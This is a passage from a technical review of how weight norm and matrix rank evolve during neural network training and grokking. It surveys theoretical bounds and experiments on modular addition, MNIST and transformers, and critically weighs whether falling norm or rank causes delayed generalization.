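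Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, extended the staircase to attention. An attention head contains four weight matrices, which act in pairs. The product W_K W_Qᵀ determines how much each position in the input draws on every other, and W_V W_Oᵀ determines what information it takes from them. If all four matrices are diagonal, each diagonal entry of a product is one weight times another, as in u = ab.

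They prove that if the initial weights have size α, training proceeds in stages that each last a time proportional to log(1/α). The loss barely moves during most of a stage. At the end of the stage, at most one new entry becomes non-negligible, so the rank of one product in one head rises by at most one.

The proof requires demanding conditions besides diagonal matrices and a vanishing α. The network must have no ReLUs, and only its attention weights are trained, by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. No two entries may become active at the same time, and each stage must settle at a strict local minimum among the active weights. The last condition fails for cross-entropy when the weights grow without bound, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularization might fix this.

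They then dropped these conditions and trained ordinary transformers, using vision transformers on the image sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They trained every layer with full matrices, Adam and cross-entropy. At intervals they subtracted the initial value of each product from its current value and measured the stable rank of the difference. The stable rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with the initial spectrum. The rise was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank grew less.

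They also varied the size of the initial weights in a six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Smaller initial weights gave differences of lower rank and more distinct stages, as the theory predicts. This test supports the mechanism better than the rank curves do. Many processes could produce a gradual rise in rank, and because the curves average over heads, they could not show the rank of a single head increasing by one.

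### Why weight decay lowers rank

*SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite prediction for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of B training examples. The proof is short and first appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022).

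For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one. A batch gradient therefore has rank at most B. With a penalty of λ times the squared norm, each step multiplies the weight matrix W by 1 − 2ηλ and then subtracts η times the batch gradient G. Going back n steps from step T gives

W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_(T−n) − η [G_(T−1) + (1 − 2ηλ) G_(T−2) + … + (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ⁻¹ G_(T−n)].

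The bracket contains n gradients, each of rank at most B, so its rank is at most nB. Everything older is in the first term, which shrinks exponentially with n. According to *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), weight decay makes the layer depend mainly on gradients from roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, and these can supply only a limited number of directions.

Choosing n large enough gives the bound. For any tolerance ε, late enough in training, the normalized matrix W/‖W‖ lies within ε of some matrix of rank at most

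r = m B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

Here m is the number of times the layer is applied within one example, which is once for a fully connected layer and once per image patch for a convolution. The training examples determine which directions each gradient contains, but B examples contribute at most mB of them. Because the proof only counts directions, the bound does not depend on the inputs or labels, and it is the same for random labels as for true ones.

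The claim requires the matrix norm to settle during training, meaning that the ratio of successive norms tends to 1. Without this condition the claim would be false, because weight decay alone shrinks a matrix uniformly and leaves its rank unchanged. The low rank comes instead from new gradients replacing old weights.

The bound is also very loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008 to show that the bound can fall below the maximum possible rank. At ε = 0.3, it limits the rank to about 7,100. The standard modular-addition run has 3,830 examples in every batch, and its weights shrink by a thousandth per step. For that run, the same formula gives a bound of more than ten million at ε = 0.1, although the matrices can have a rank of at most a few hundred. The proof doesn't cover that run anyway, because AdamW rescales each gradient entry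 separately, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank update.

The qualitative predictions were more accurate. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered this count, though batch size made little difference without weight decay. Among networks that fit the training set perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and somewhat higher test accuracy. But batch size affects more than rank, so the lower rank may not explain the higher accuracy, and they call the effect on test performance marginal.

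Low rank can also arise without small batches. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, proved a low-rank result for gradient descent on the whole training set, at points where the loss gradient and weight decay balance exactly. (Their "stable rank" is the square root of the stable rank used here.) In their experiments, stronger decay lowered the average rank even in networks that made many classification mistakes, so low rank alone is not a reliable sign of generalization.

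The equation for a single direction shows how decay does this without batches. If both layers also decay at rate λ, it becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u).

Every strength now ends at s − λ, or at zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.1, the strengths 4 and 1 become 3.9 and 0.9. With λ = 1.5, they become 2.5 and 0, so the network loses the weaker direction.

Depth strengthens the bias toward low rank. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, use the fact that the smallest squared weight norm with which L linear layers can represent a matrix is L times the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, the spectra (4, 0) and (2, 2) both require a squared norm of 8. With four layers, the rank-one spectrum (4, 0) still requires 8, but (2, 2) requires about 11.3.

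With more than two layers, training can also get stuck at a solution whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot proved for matrix completion that with small enough λ and η, SGD always has some chance of jumping to a lower-rank solution and no chance of jumping back. They note that the wait can be extremely long, and the proof assumes that each step samples a matrix entry independently. In a small experiment, a three-layer network learning a 2 × 2 matrix jumped to rank one near step 2,000. Wang and Jacot then started new runs from various points on its path, with weaker weight decay so that the network could fit the known entries closely. Only the runs that started after the jump got the missing entry right.

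This result is the closest of these to grokking, because the model fails on unseen data before the rank falls and succeeds afterwards. The fall helps because the correct matrix has low rank. If the answer needed two directions, the same jump to lower rank would discard one of them.

### How rank can rise and fall at once

The staircase describes the learned change in the weights, which starts near zero, while the decay bound describes the whole matrix, which in practice starts as random numbers with nearly full rank. Boix-Adserà and colleagues explain Yu and Wu's finding that trained transformer weights are not low-rank by saying that the learned change can have low rank even when the initial weights do not. *InRank* proves that the curve for a single direction also holds for the accumulated update when a two-layer linear network starts from larger, suitably aligned weights.

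Suppose a 10 × 10 matrix starts with all its singular values equal to 1, and learning adds 4 to one of them and then 1 to another. Without weight decay, the rank of the accumulated update rises from 0 to 2. The full matrix ends with singular values 5, 2 and eight 1s. Its rank is still 10, but its effective rank falls from 10 to 8.0 because the spectrum is less even.

We now add weight decay and assume that the gradient maintains the learned strengths while the initial weights fade. The table gives effective ranks for the learned part, the full matrix and the accumulated update.

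| Learned strengths | Initial weights remaining | Learned part | Full matrix | Accumulated update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | – | 10 | – |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 4, 1 | 10% | 1.65 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 4, 1 | 1% | 1.65 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

The rank of the learned part rises while that of the full matrix falls, and they approach the same value because only the learned part remains once the initial weights are gone. As the last column shows, the accumulated update can have high rank under strong decay even though the network has learned only two things, because erasing the initial weights changes the matrix in every direction. Subtracting the faded initial weights instead of the original ones would recover the learned part.

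The example also suggests when rank should fall. At the decay rate of the standard modular-addition run, the initial weights would shrink to a hundredth of their size in about 4,600 steps, roughly half the time it takes the test loss to start falling. If this decay alone lowered the rank, most of the drop would come early in the delay before generalization, and it would look the same in a network that never generalized. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* connects grokking with falling rank, but a drop at the moment of generalization would need another cause, such as the network losing the directions it had used to memorize the training data.

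## When the norm peaks and falls in freely trained networks

The simplest way to study the norm is to record it during ordinary training and compare its curve with the accuracy curves. In grokking runs with weight decay, the norm tends to rise while the network memorizes, peak, and then fall, with test accuracy jumping during the fall. This order of events is weak evidence that the fall causes the jump, because weight decay tends to pull the norm down after memorization whether or not the network ever generalizes.

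### The peak, the fall and the jump

Truong and colleagues recorded the weight norm of a small fully connected network learning modular addition. The norm peaked near step 340, during memorization, and test accuracy jumped later, as the norm fell. Once the network fits its training examples, weight decay outweighs the loss gradient, so the peak roughly marks the end of memorization and does not depend on unseen examples.

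The norm hardly changed during the jump in test accuracy. For addition modulo 59, it went from 55.0 at 80% accuracy to 54.2 at 95%. The norm at which networks grokked was lower with stronger weight decay, at about 63, 55 and 49 for coefficients of 0.3, 1 and 3. For a fixed task and coefficient, the norm was nearly constant, which led Truong and colleagues to control it directly.

Nanda and colleagues saw more structure in the norm of their transformer. The trained network adds by rotation at five frequencies, so they could track rotation and memorization separately. To compute the "restricted loss", they kept only those frequencies in the network's outputs, which shows how well rotation works alone. For the "excluded loss", they removed them and measured the error on the training examples, which stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

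Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights fell smoothly. From step 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights fell much more sharply, and the test loss fell with it. The slope of the norm curve thus changes at each change of phase, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives the network both to build the rotation method and to remove the memorized answers. They also found that the network took much longer to grok with weaker decay.

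The bend near step 9,400 is a better candidate for a marker than the peak because it coincides with the fall in test loss. On their account, though, weight decay lowers both the norm and the test loss by removing the memorized answers once the rotation method can replace them, so the norm drop doesn't itself cause the improvement. It is also unclear how general the bend is, since the norm moved little during the jump in Truong and colleagues' network.

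### How early the fall begins

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) studied two standard settings, the same modular-addition transformer and a three-layer network on MNIST. In both, the norm usually started to fall before test accuracy rose quickly. They conclude that a falling norm is sufficient but not necessary for grokking, and they support the sufficiency claim with a theorem.

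The theorem concerns robustness, meaning how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. A smaller norm makes a network more robust, provided that the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves around the trained weights) does not rise enough to offset this. A robust network should then answer correctly on any test example close enough to a training example. As the norm and sharpness fall, the allowed distance grows and more of the test set falls within it.

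This may be reasonable for images, but it does not work for modular addition. The theorem applies only to distances of at most 1. In the encoding that Tan and Huang describe, each number is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so two different pairs of numbers are always at least √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. No test pair is close enough to a training pair, so the theorem guarantees nothing about test accuracy. Closeness is also a poor guide in this task, because changing only one of the two numbers always changes the answer.

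Tan and Huang also derive an accuracy curve that closely matches the observed jump. But they set four constants by hand and assume a particular rate at which the norm and sharpness shrink, so the curve is fitted to the jump and doesn't test their explanation. A low norm also isn't sufficient for grokking in practice. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, most networks with a decay coefficient of 2 never grokked, despite their low average norm.

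In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) re-examined the MNIST set-up from *Omnigrok*, with its enlarged initial weights and 1,000 training images. At intervals during training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the activations just before the network's last layer, to measure how much useful information they contained. The classifier's accuracy fell before grokking, so training was making the network's internal representation worse. Test accuracy ended at only about 80%, and grokking disappeared once they used ordinary initial weights and more training data. They attribute the late improvement to a poorly adjusted last layer on top of a degraded representation. If they are right, the norm curve in this set-up describes recovery from a bad start, which may have little in common with how a network learns to add.

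### The norm at the moment of generalization

Two studies from 2026 measured how large the norm is when the network generalizes. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained six networks on addition modulo 97, one run each. Every 2,000 steps, they recorded the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In the five networks of width 512, the RMS norm was 0.0219 ± 0.0032 when test accuracy reached 99%. The sixth network, of width 256, generalized at 0.0695.

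The last column of the table, calculated from the shrinkage formula, gives the number of steps weight decay alone would need to bring the norm from its initial value to its value at the jump. The fully connected networks used SGD with momentum 0.9, which makes an ordinary weight penalty shrink the weights at about ten times the rate ηλ. GELU and ReLU are the nonlinear functions applied between layers.

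| Network | Initial RMS norm | RMS norm at the jump | Delay (steps) | Steps needed by decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 256, GELU, λ = 0.002 | 0.372 | 0.0695 | 32,000 | 8,400 |
| 4 layers, GELU, λ = 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0236 | 54,000 | 14,500 |
| 4 layers, GELU, λ = 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.0225 | 26,000 | 7,400 |
| 4 layers, ReLU, λ = 0.0005 | 0.209 | 0.0219 | 180,000 | 15,000 |
| Transformer, λ = 1 | 0.126 | 0.0254 | 58,000 | 1,600 |
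| Transformer, λ = 5 | 0.120 | 0.0160 | 12,000 | 400 |

Manir and Rupa interpret these results as evidence of a threshold that depends on the network's width. They rely most on the comparison between ReLU and GELU, where the norms at the jump were 0.0219 and 0.0225 but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. They infer that the activation function changes how fast the norm reaches the threshold but not the threshold itself. However, the two networks had different decay coefficients. With the same coefficient, the ReLU network took only 3.3 times as long.

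A bigger problem for the threshold interpretation is that the norms could match without a threshold. Weight decay could have brought the ReLU network to its final norm in about a twelfth of the delay, and the transformers to theirs in an even smaller fraction. Manir and Rupa describe all six norm curves as falling rapidly towards a low plateau. The slower networks therefore probably spent most of the delay near that plateau, where the loss gradient balances weight decay. Because the norm barely changes there, two networks can generalize at very different times and still have matching norms.

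The values also agree less closely than the average suggests. The two transformers, which differ only in weight decay, have the highest and lowest of the five values, 59% apart. Based on the layer sizes given, a transformer has nearly three times as many weights as a four-layer network, so its total norm is about 1.7 times as large at the same RMS norm. None of the six curves shows an early peak, but a peak near step 340 could have been missed because it would fall between two recordings.

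Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, sweeping 384 combinations of task, width, training-set size, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked. Kataria then chose 20 combinations with fast, medium and slow generalization and recorded the norm every 100 steps. Fourteen of them had a real gap between memorization and generalization, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The median ratio of the norm at generalization to the norm at memorization was 0.42, and the middle half of the runs had ratios between 0.31 and 0.54.

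The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.83). But with only 14 runs, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Kataria also states that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but gives no figure for this and elsewhere lists it as a prediction still to be tested.

Even if the prediction holds, the result would be hard to interpret. Both the learning rate and the decay coefficient varied thirtyfold in the sweep, and raising either one makes weight decay act faster. In Kataria's fit, raising either one also makes generalization happen earlier. How fast the norm falls and when the network generalizes would therefore be correlated even if the norm had no influence on generalization. A better test would compare runs that share the same learning rate and decay coefficient but differ in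 how fast their norm falls.

### Why a falling curve precedes any late event

If the norm peaks at step 340 and falls for the rest of training, it is lower at steps 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 than it was at memorization. If the norm kept falling in Kataria's 14 runs, it would also be lower at a randomly chosen later step in every run. The result therefore adds nothing to the observation that the norm falls steadily. The size of the ratio could be informative, but only when compared with networks that memorized under the same settings and failed to generalize, and Kataria's 20 runs were chosen by how quickly they generalized.

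An early peak is no more useful as an advance sign of generalization, because it appears at about the same point whether the network will generalize after 5,000 steps, after 50,000 or not at all. The norm can also stop changing while accuracy is still changing. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the norm of a fully connected network with a decay coefficient of 0.01 fell or settled at a lower value, while test accuracy peaked, slipped slightly and then stayed on a long plateau.

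*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear. It helps more to compare networks that generalize differently, or to look for networks that generalize late without any fall in the norm, than to record more successful runs, which will not settle the causal question.

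### Similar norms, different outcomes

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, made the first kind of comparison. They trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on both 5,000 and 7,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times the standard size and a decay coefficient of 0.01. With 5,000 images, the deeper networks grokked. With 7,000, their test accuracy rose in two surges, the first alongside training accuracy and the second after the network had fit its training set. Yet the norm curves for the two training sets largely overlapped, falling smoothly with no visible sign of either surge.

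The training settings may explain the overlap. If the decay was independent of the gradient, as in AdamW, it would by itself reduce the norm to 37% of its initial value over the 100,000 steps, whatever the training images were. With such large initial weights, this shrinkage could easily hide changes due to learning.

Feature rank did separate the runs. Fan and colleagues computed it from a layer's activations, as the numerical rank of their covariance matrix, rather than from the layer's weights. In the 12-layer network that improved in two surges, feature rank fell at first, rose during the first surge, and fell again during the second. Fan and colleagues suggest that feature rank is a more promising indicator than the norm. However, it is weak evidence about the rank of the weights, since a matrix of high rank can still produce low-rank activations if its inputs vary in only a few directions.

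*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested the norm as a predictor in small language models. One task was to turn English statements into questions. "The dog that has barked is asleep" becomes "Is the dog that has barked asleep?", which requires moving the verb of the main clause rather than the first auxiliary verb. The training examples fit either rule, but the test sentences fit only the correct one. The models learned the correct rule long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off, a delay that Murty and colleagues call structural grokking.

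They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds at each depth. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Every 3,000 steps, they measured the norm divided by the number of layers, and attention sparsity, which is high when each position in the text draws on only a few others. Both grew throughout training at every depth they plotted, whether or not the models generalized. According to their analysis, the shallow models ended with the largest norms and the sparsest attention but never learned the correct rule.

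The paper's introduction gives the opposite order, with both measures increasing with depth. Either way, a measure that only rises or only falls with depth cannot identify the intermediate depths that succeed. A third measure was highest at the best depth. It captures how closely a tree-shaped computation, built up phrase by phrase, can approximate the model's own. These results are good evidence against using the norm to choose between depths, though the norm might still distinguish successful from failed seeds at a single depth.

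### Late generalization with a rising norm

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay. The networks reached high test accuracy even though their norm rose continuously. Singh and colleagues argue that grokking therefore does not require a falling norm.

Each of their networks, however, was a "student" trained partly to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", a network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. Without a teacher, networks trained with Adam and no decay failed to grok within 15,000 steps, even with 30% of the possible pairs as training data, whereas the students generalized much sooner. The experiment shows that a network can reach a general solution with a large and growing norm, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary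 grokking, where the network must find that solution from the training labels alone.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the 529 possible pairs. They used squared error and plain gradient descent, with no weight decay and no teacher. Test performance still improved late, and the norm rose during training. They saw the same in a regression task with a polynomial target. These runs challenge Boursier and colleagues' view that regression needs weight decay to grok. They are more direct evidence against it than the Adam-trained example in *Omnigrok*.

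In these runs, the weights keep changing after the network has fit its training data because the training loss is low but not yet zero, and the remaining error supplies a gradient. Much like Lyu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a late switch from fixed initial features (lazy training) to learned ones, but in their account weight decay does not cause the switch. Large initial weights make a network lazier, which in their view explains why the initial norm affects grokking. To test this, they changed the scale of the network's output instead of its weights. On MNIST, that alone could remove the delay while the initial norm stayed the same. Chou and colleagues dispute a strict version of this account because they found that, in several algorithmic tasks, the internal representation was already improving before test accuracy rose.

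The polynomial task also shows what determines the direction of the norm. The target is ½(β·x)², where x is an input with D components and β is a fixed vector. The network's output is the average over its hidden units of α[h + (ε/2)h²], where h = w·x, w is the unit's weight vector, and α and ε are constants. From Kumar and colleagues' formula for the test error, a perfect solution requires the average squared length of the weight vectors to be

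|β|² / (αε).

At initialization, this average is D. If |β|² also equals D, a network with αε = 1/4 has to double its norm to reach the perfect solution, while one with αε = 4 has to halve it. Neither case involves weight decay. The norm rises or falls depending on whether it starts below or above the norm of the solution that generalizes.

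## Rank measurements during grokking

In Fan and colleagues' image classifiers, the weight norm fell almost identically in runs with different accuracy curves, while the rank of the activations changed along with accuracy. Later studies measured the rank of the weight matrices. In transformers, this rank falls around the time of grokking, but weight decay alone causes part of the drop, and at least one kind of network groks with little change in rank.

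### Falling rank and the jump in test accuracy

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis repeats two known grokking experiments: Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer for modular addition, and Fan and colleagues' 12-layer network, which he trained on 2,000 MNIST images. He computed the singular values of every weight matrix throughout training. In both experiments, the effective rank of the matrices dropped when the test loss dropped.

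The thesis uses "effective rank" for the entropy H of the normalized singular values, whereas Roy and Vetterli use exp(H). Drops look smaller in H, so if exp(H) halves from 100 to 50, H falls only 15%, from 4.61 to 3.91. For larger networks, Yunis also divides H by the ordinary rank, so a matrix with 512 equally strong channels gets about a third of the value of one with 128. The curves can therefore be used to time a change within one matrix, but they are a poor way to compare the size of a drop across layers or papers.

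Yunis concluded that grokking and low-rank weights both require enough weight decay, and this held when the transformer trained on 30% of the addition table. Grokking also depended on decay in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), where all 24 runs with decay grokked, compared with 1 of 24 without it. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that grokking on modular addition requires a decay coefficient of at least about 0.016, and that too much decay also prevents it.

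Yunis's runs with more data complicate the conclusion. With 90% of the table and no weight decay, the transformer generalized and had low-rank weights from early in training. With 70% of the data, no decay and settings that produce slingshots, the weights again became low-rank while the test loss improved gradually. These runs are better evidence of a link between low rank and generalization than the 30% runs, because the two occurred together even without decay.

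### The random-label control

A sweep over weight decay coefficients cannot show whether low rank comes from learning or from decay, even if the runs with stronger decay also generalize better. Yunis ran such sweeps on an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model, and stronger decay generally gave lower rank. But Galanti and colleagues' bound shows that decay can lower rank whatever the labels are.

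Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 twice without weight decay, once with the true labels and once with random ones, keeping the images, architecture and optimizer the same. Both networks fit their training set perfectly, but the inner layers ended with much lower rank under true labels. A convolutional network, also trained without decay, gave a similar but weaker result. Weight decay therefore cannot explain the difference in rank between true and random labels.

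Even with this control, it is unclear whether the higher rank comes from the extra memorizing that random labels require. These were also ordinary image-classification runs with no grokking delay, so they cannot show when rank falls relative to a late jump in test accuracy.

### An early fall from decay and a later one with grokking

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with a decay coefficient of 1, using 30 random seeds and saving the weights every 250 steps. The 29 runs that grokked had all fit their training data by step 250, but they first reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This spread makes it possible to tell whether rank follows memorization or generalization.

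The effective rank (here exp(H)) of the matrix leading into the transformer's fully connected block fell twice. The first fall took it to about 60% of its initial value and was unrelated to grokking. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the initial random weights, which had supplied most of the weak directions, to 2% of their original size. The second fall was sharp and followed each network's jump in accuracy. It was steepest about 900 steps after the network reached 95% accuracy, and the two times had a correlation of 0.99 across networks. This agrees with Yunis's curves, because two changes 900 steps apart look simultaneous on a plot covering tens of thousands of steps.

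The second fall in rank came too late to predict grokking. It began when test accuracy was about 34% on average, and in 28 of the 29 networks test accuracy had already passed 10%.

Its likely cause is the loss of the directions that the network had used for memorizing. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of each matrix they had to keep so that the network's outputs changed by no more than 10%. The count fell from 27–53 per matrix, 3,000 steps before the networks reached 95%, to 8–13 at the end of training. For most matrices, it fell at about the same time as Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss rose. A rise in excluded loss is the sign that a network is discarding its memorized answers.

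Networks that memorized without grokking lost much less rank. After step 4,000, the effective rank fell by 15–23% in seven such runs, against about 60% in the runs that grokked. Six of the seven used weaker weight decay, with coefficients of 0.1 or 0.3, so the difference may partly reflect the decay setting. The seventh had the same settings as the grokking runs, which makes it the right comparison, but it is only one run. The grokking networks had about the same effective rank as this one before they grokked, and a much lower effective rank afterwards.

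Lee's logs cover many more networks but are less informative about grokking. In the 512 networks trained with AdamW, Lee logged stable rank at every step up to 300 and every 100 steps after that. The average over layers 2–5 fell to about 6–7 by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 150,000. The learning rate and decay coefficient match those of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, so the fall came while weight decay was shrinking the initial weights. Lee doesn't report when the networks grokked, and the average includes the 14 that never generalized, so the logs don't show whether the fall is related to generalization.

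Stable rank can stay flat while the weights are still reorganizing. Lee also measured how well each layer's strongest output direction matched the next layer's strongest input direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match rose from about 0.4 at step 10,000 to between 0.81 and 0.97 at step 30,000, long after the average stable rank had levelled off. It ended just as high in the 14 failed networks.

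The optimizer can shift such changes considerably. Lee trained another 512 networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step. Only 0.2% of them had a singular value above the noise level in all four layers at step 20,000, but 92% did by step 40,000.

The full weight matrices lose rank in these grokking runs, in two stages in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. Theory predicts that rank rises in steps when the initial weights are small, and none of the runs shows this. That doesn't refute the theory, because the initial weights fade during training and could hide any steps in the learned part.

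### A network that groks at nearly full rank

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the same addition task, using squared error and a decay coefficient of 0.01. It reached 95% test accuracy near step 12,600. The effective rank of its first layer did not fall while test accuracy jumped; it was 115.7 at step 10,000 and 115.9 at step 12,500. The rank began to fall slowly near step 19,000 and was still 104 at step 100,000.

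Weight decay reduced the later decline in rank from 15% without decay to 0.5% with a coefficient of 0.1, the opposite of its usual effect. The networks generalized at about the same time with and without decay. Rank declined because the strongest directions grew while the weaker ones kept their size, and weight decay limited that growth.

The growth in turn depended on ε, the tiny constant added to AdamW's divisor for numerical stability. Late in training, the gradients were so small that ε dominated the divisor, and the optimizer behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε. Mehendale and Chopra continued training from step 20,000 with ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. Effective rank then ended at 117.8 instead of 104.8, so whether rank fell depended on ε. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

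The two architectures differ because their solutions need different numbers of directions. Both represent numbers as waves, but the transformer uses only about four frequencies. Each frequency needs a sine and a cosine, so about eight directions are enough for the transformer's embedding (the matrix that encodes the input numbers). The one-layer network spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies. Grokking lowers rank when the general solution needs few directions, but there is no reason to expect this when the solution needs nearly all of them.

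### Forcing the rank down

If low rank causes generalization, imposing it early should help. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, by Mingyu Li, seems to find that it does. The experiments used a two-layer transformer that normalizes its queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much each position draws on the others. Multiplying the query or key matrix by a constant therefore doesn't change the output. Once the network has memorized its training set and the gradients are close to zero, ordinary weight decay only rescales these matrices, so it doesn't change the network's behaviour.

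Low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from every singular value, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks each by the same fraction. For example, subtracting 1 from the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0, which lowers the effective rank from 3.36 to 1.75. In the experiments, Li scaled the subtraction so that each step was about as large overall as a step of ordinary decay with the same coefficient.

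When 40% of the addition table was used for training, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. Under ordinary decay, stable rank stayed near 25 and test accuracy stayed below 50% over the same period. The advantage over ordinary decay was clearest with 40–60% of the table and intermediate coefficients.

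Li concedes that the order of events does not prove cause and says that the results need repeating with more random seeds. The baseline is also a concern, because the largest decay coefficient in the comparison was 0.05, against 1 in the standard modular-addition run. Unless the learning rate was much higher, ordinary decay may have been too weak, in which case the result would show that low-rank decay beats weak decay, not that low rank speeds up grokking.

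Mehendale and Chopra tested the causal claim in a setting where ordinary decay already works. They wrote a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which caps its rank from the start of training. Even with no cap, splitting a matrix delayed grokking in the transformer and sped it up seven- to eightfold in the one-layer network, so they compared each cap with a split matrix of full rank.

The trained transformer needs only about 13 directions of the matrix leading into its fully connected block. Capping that matrix's rank at 32 left the average grokking time unchanged, at about 14,000 steps. With caps of 24 and 16, grokking came later on average, and one or two of the five runs in each group failed. Capping the embedding's rank stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, although most of the caps were well above the eight directions it needs. In the one-layer network, a penalty on the sum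 of the singular values lowered effective rank to 78.5 before grokking and delayed generalization from step 12,700 to 16,200.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking and not its cause. There is good evidence that low rank doesn't generally speed up grokking, but with only five runs per rank cap and grokking times that vary by thousands of steps, the tests could have missed a modest effect. Capping rank from the first step also restricts the search for a solution, so these tests don't rule out that losing surplus directions later in training helps.

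### Choosing a rank measure and a layer

The conclusion can depend on which rank measure a study uses. The table gives four measures of the first-layer matrix in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer network, at two steps when test accuracy was already 100%. The stable ranks are calculated from the average norm and the average largest singular value.

| Measure | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
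| Stable rank | 43 | 24 |
| Effective rank | 114 | 104 |
| Directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy | 65 | 89 |
| Directions needed to keep outputs within 10% | 122 | 127 |

Stable rank nearly halves because the largest singular value doubles. Stable rank also starts to fall around the time of grokking, more than 6,000 steps before effective rank does, so anyone who tracked only stable rank would report that rank falls at grokking. A large drop in stable rank doesn't always come from a single outlying singular value. In layers 2–5 of Lee's AdamW networks, the two largest singular values differed by only 3–4% on average late in training.

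The number of directions counted depends on the threshold. In the one-layer network, the number needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 just after grokking, but the number needed to preserve the outputs did not fall. The drop is weak evidence of compression, because the gap between the correct output and the largest incorrect one had grown more than fourfold, which made removing directions less likely to change an answer. Numerical rank has a similar weakness if its cutoff is a fraction of the largest singular value, because growth in that value raises the cutoff for all the others.

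A threshold-based rank can still work well for some networks. Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions that carry 99% of the sum of squared singular values in the output matrix of the transformer's fully connected block. The count was about 12 in the networks that grokked and 61–79 in those that did not.

The results also depend on which layer is measured. The transformer's value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, kept a high rank even after grokking. The embedding's rank fell later than that of the matrices in the fully connected block. Outside grokking, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in a 20-layer image classifier and found a noticeable loss of rank in only three layers. Averaging over all layers could hide such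 changes, and measuring only one layer could easily miss them.

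## Distance from initialization and the spectrum of accumulated updates

In the full weight matrix, a newly learned direction does not stand out until it is about as strong as the strongest random directions from initialization. The accumulated update excludes the initial weights, so it starts at exactly zero and any stepwise growth should be visible from the beginning.

*InRank* tracks all the singular values of the accumulated update in a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A few singular values grew well ahead of the rest, as the theory of gradual rank increase predicts. This held for three common weight initializations and three optimizers.

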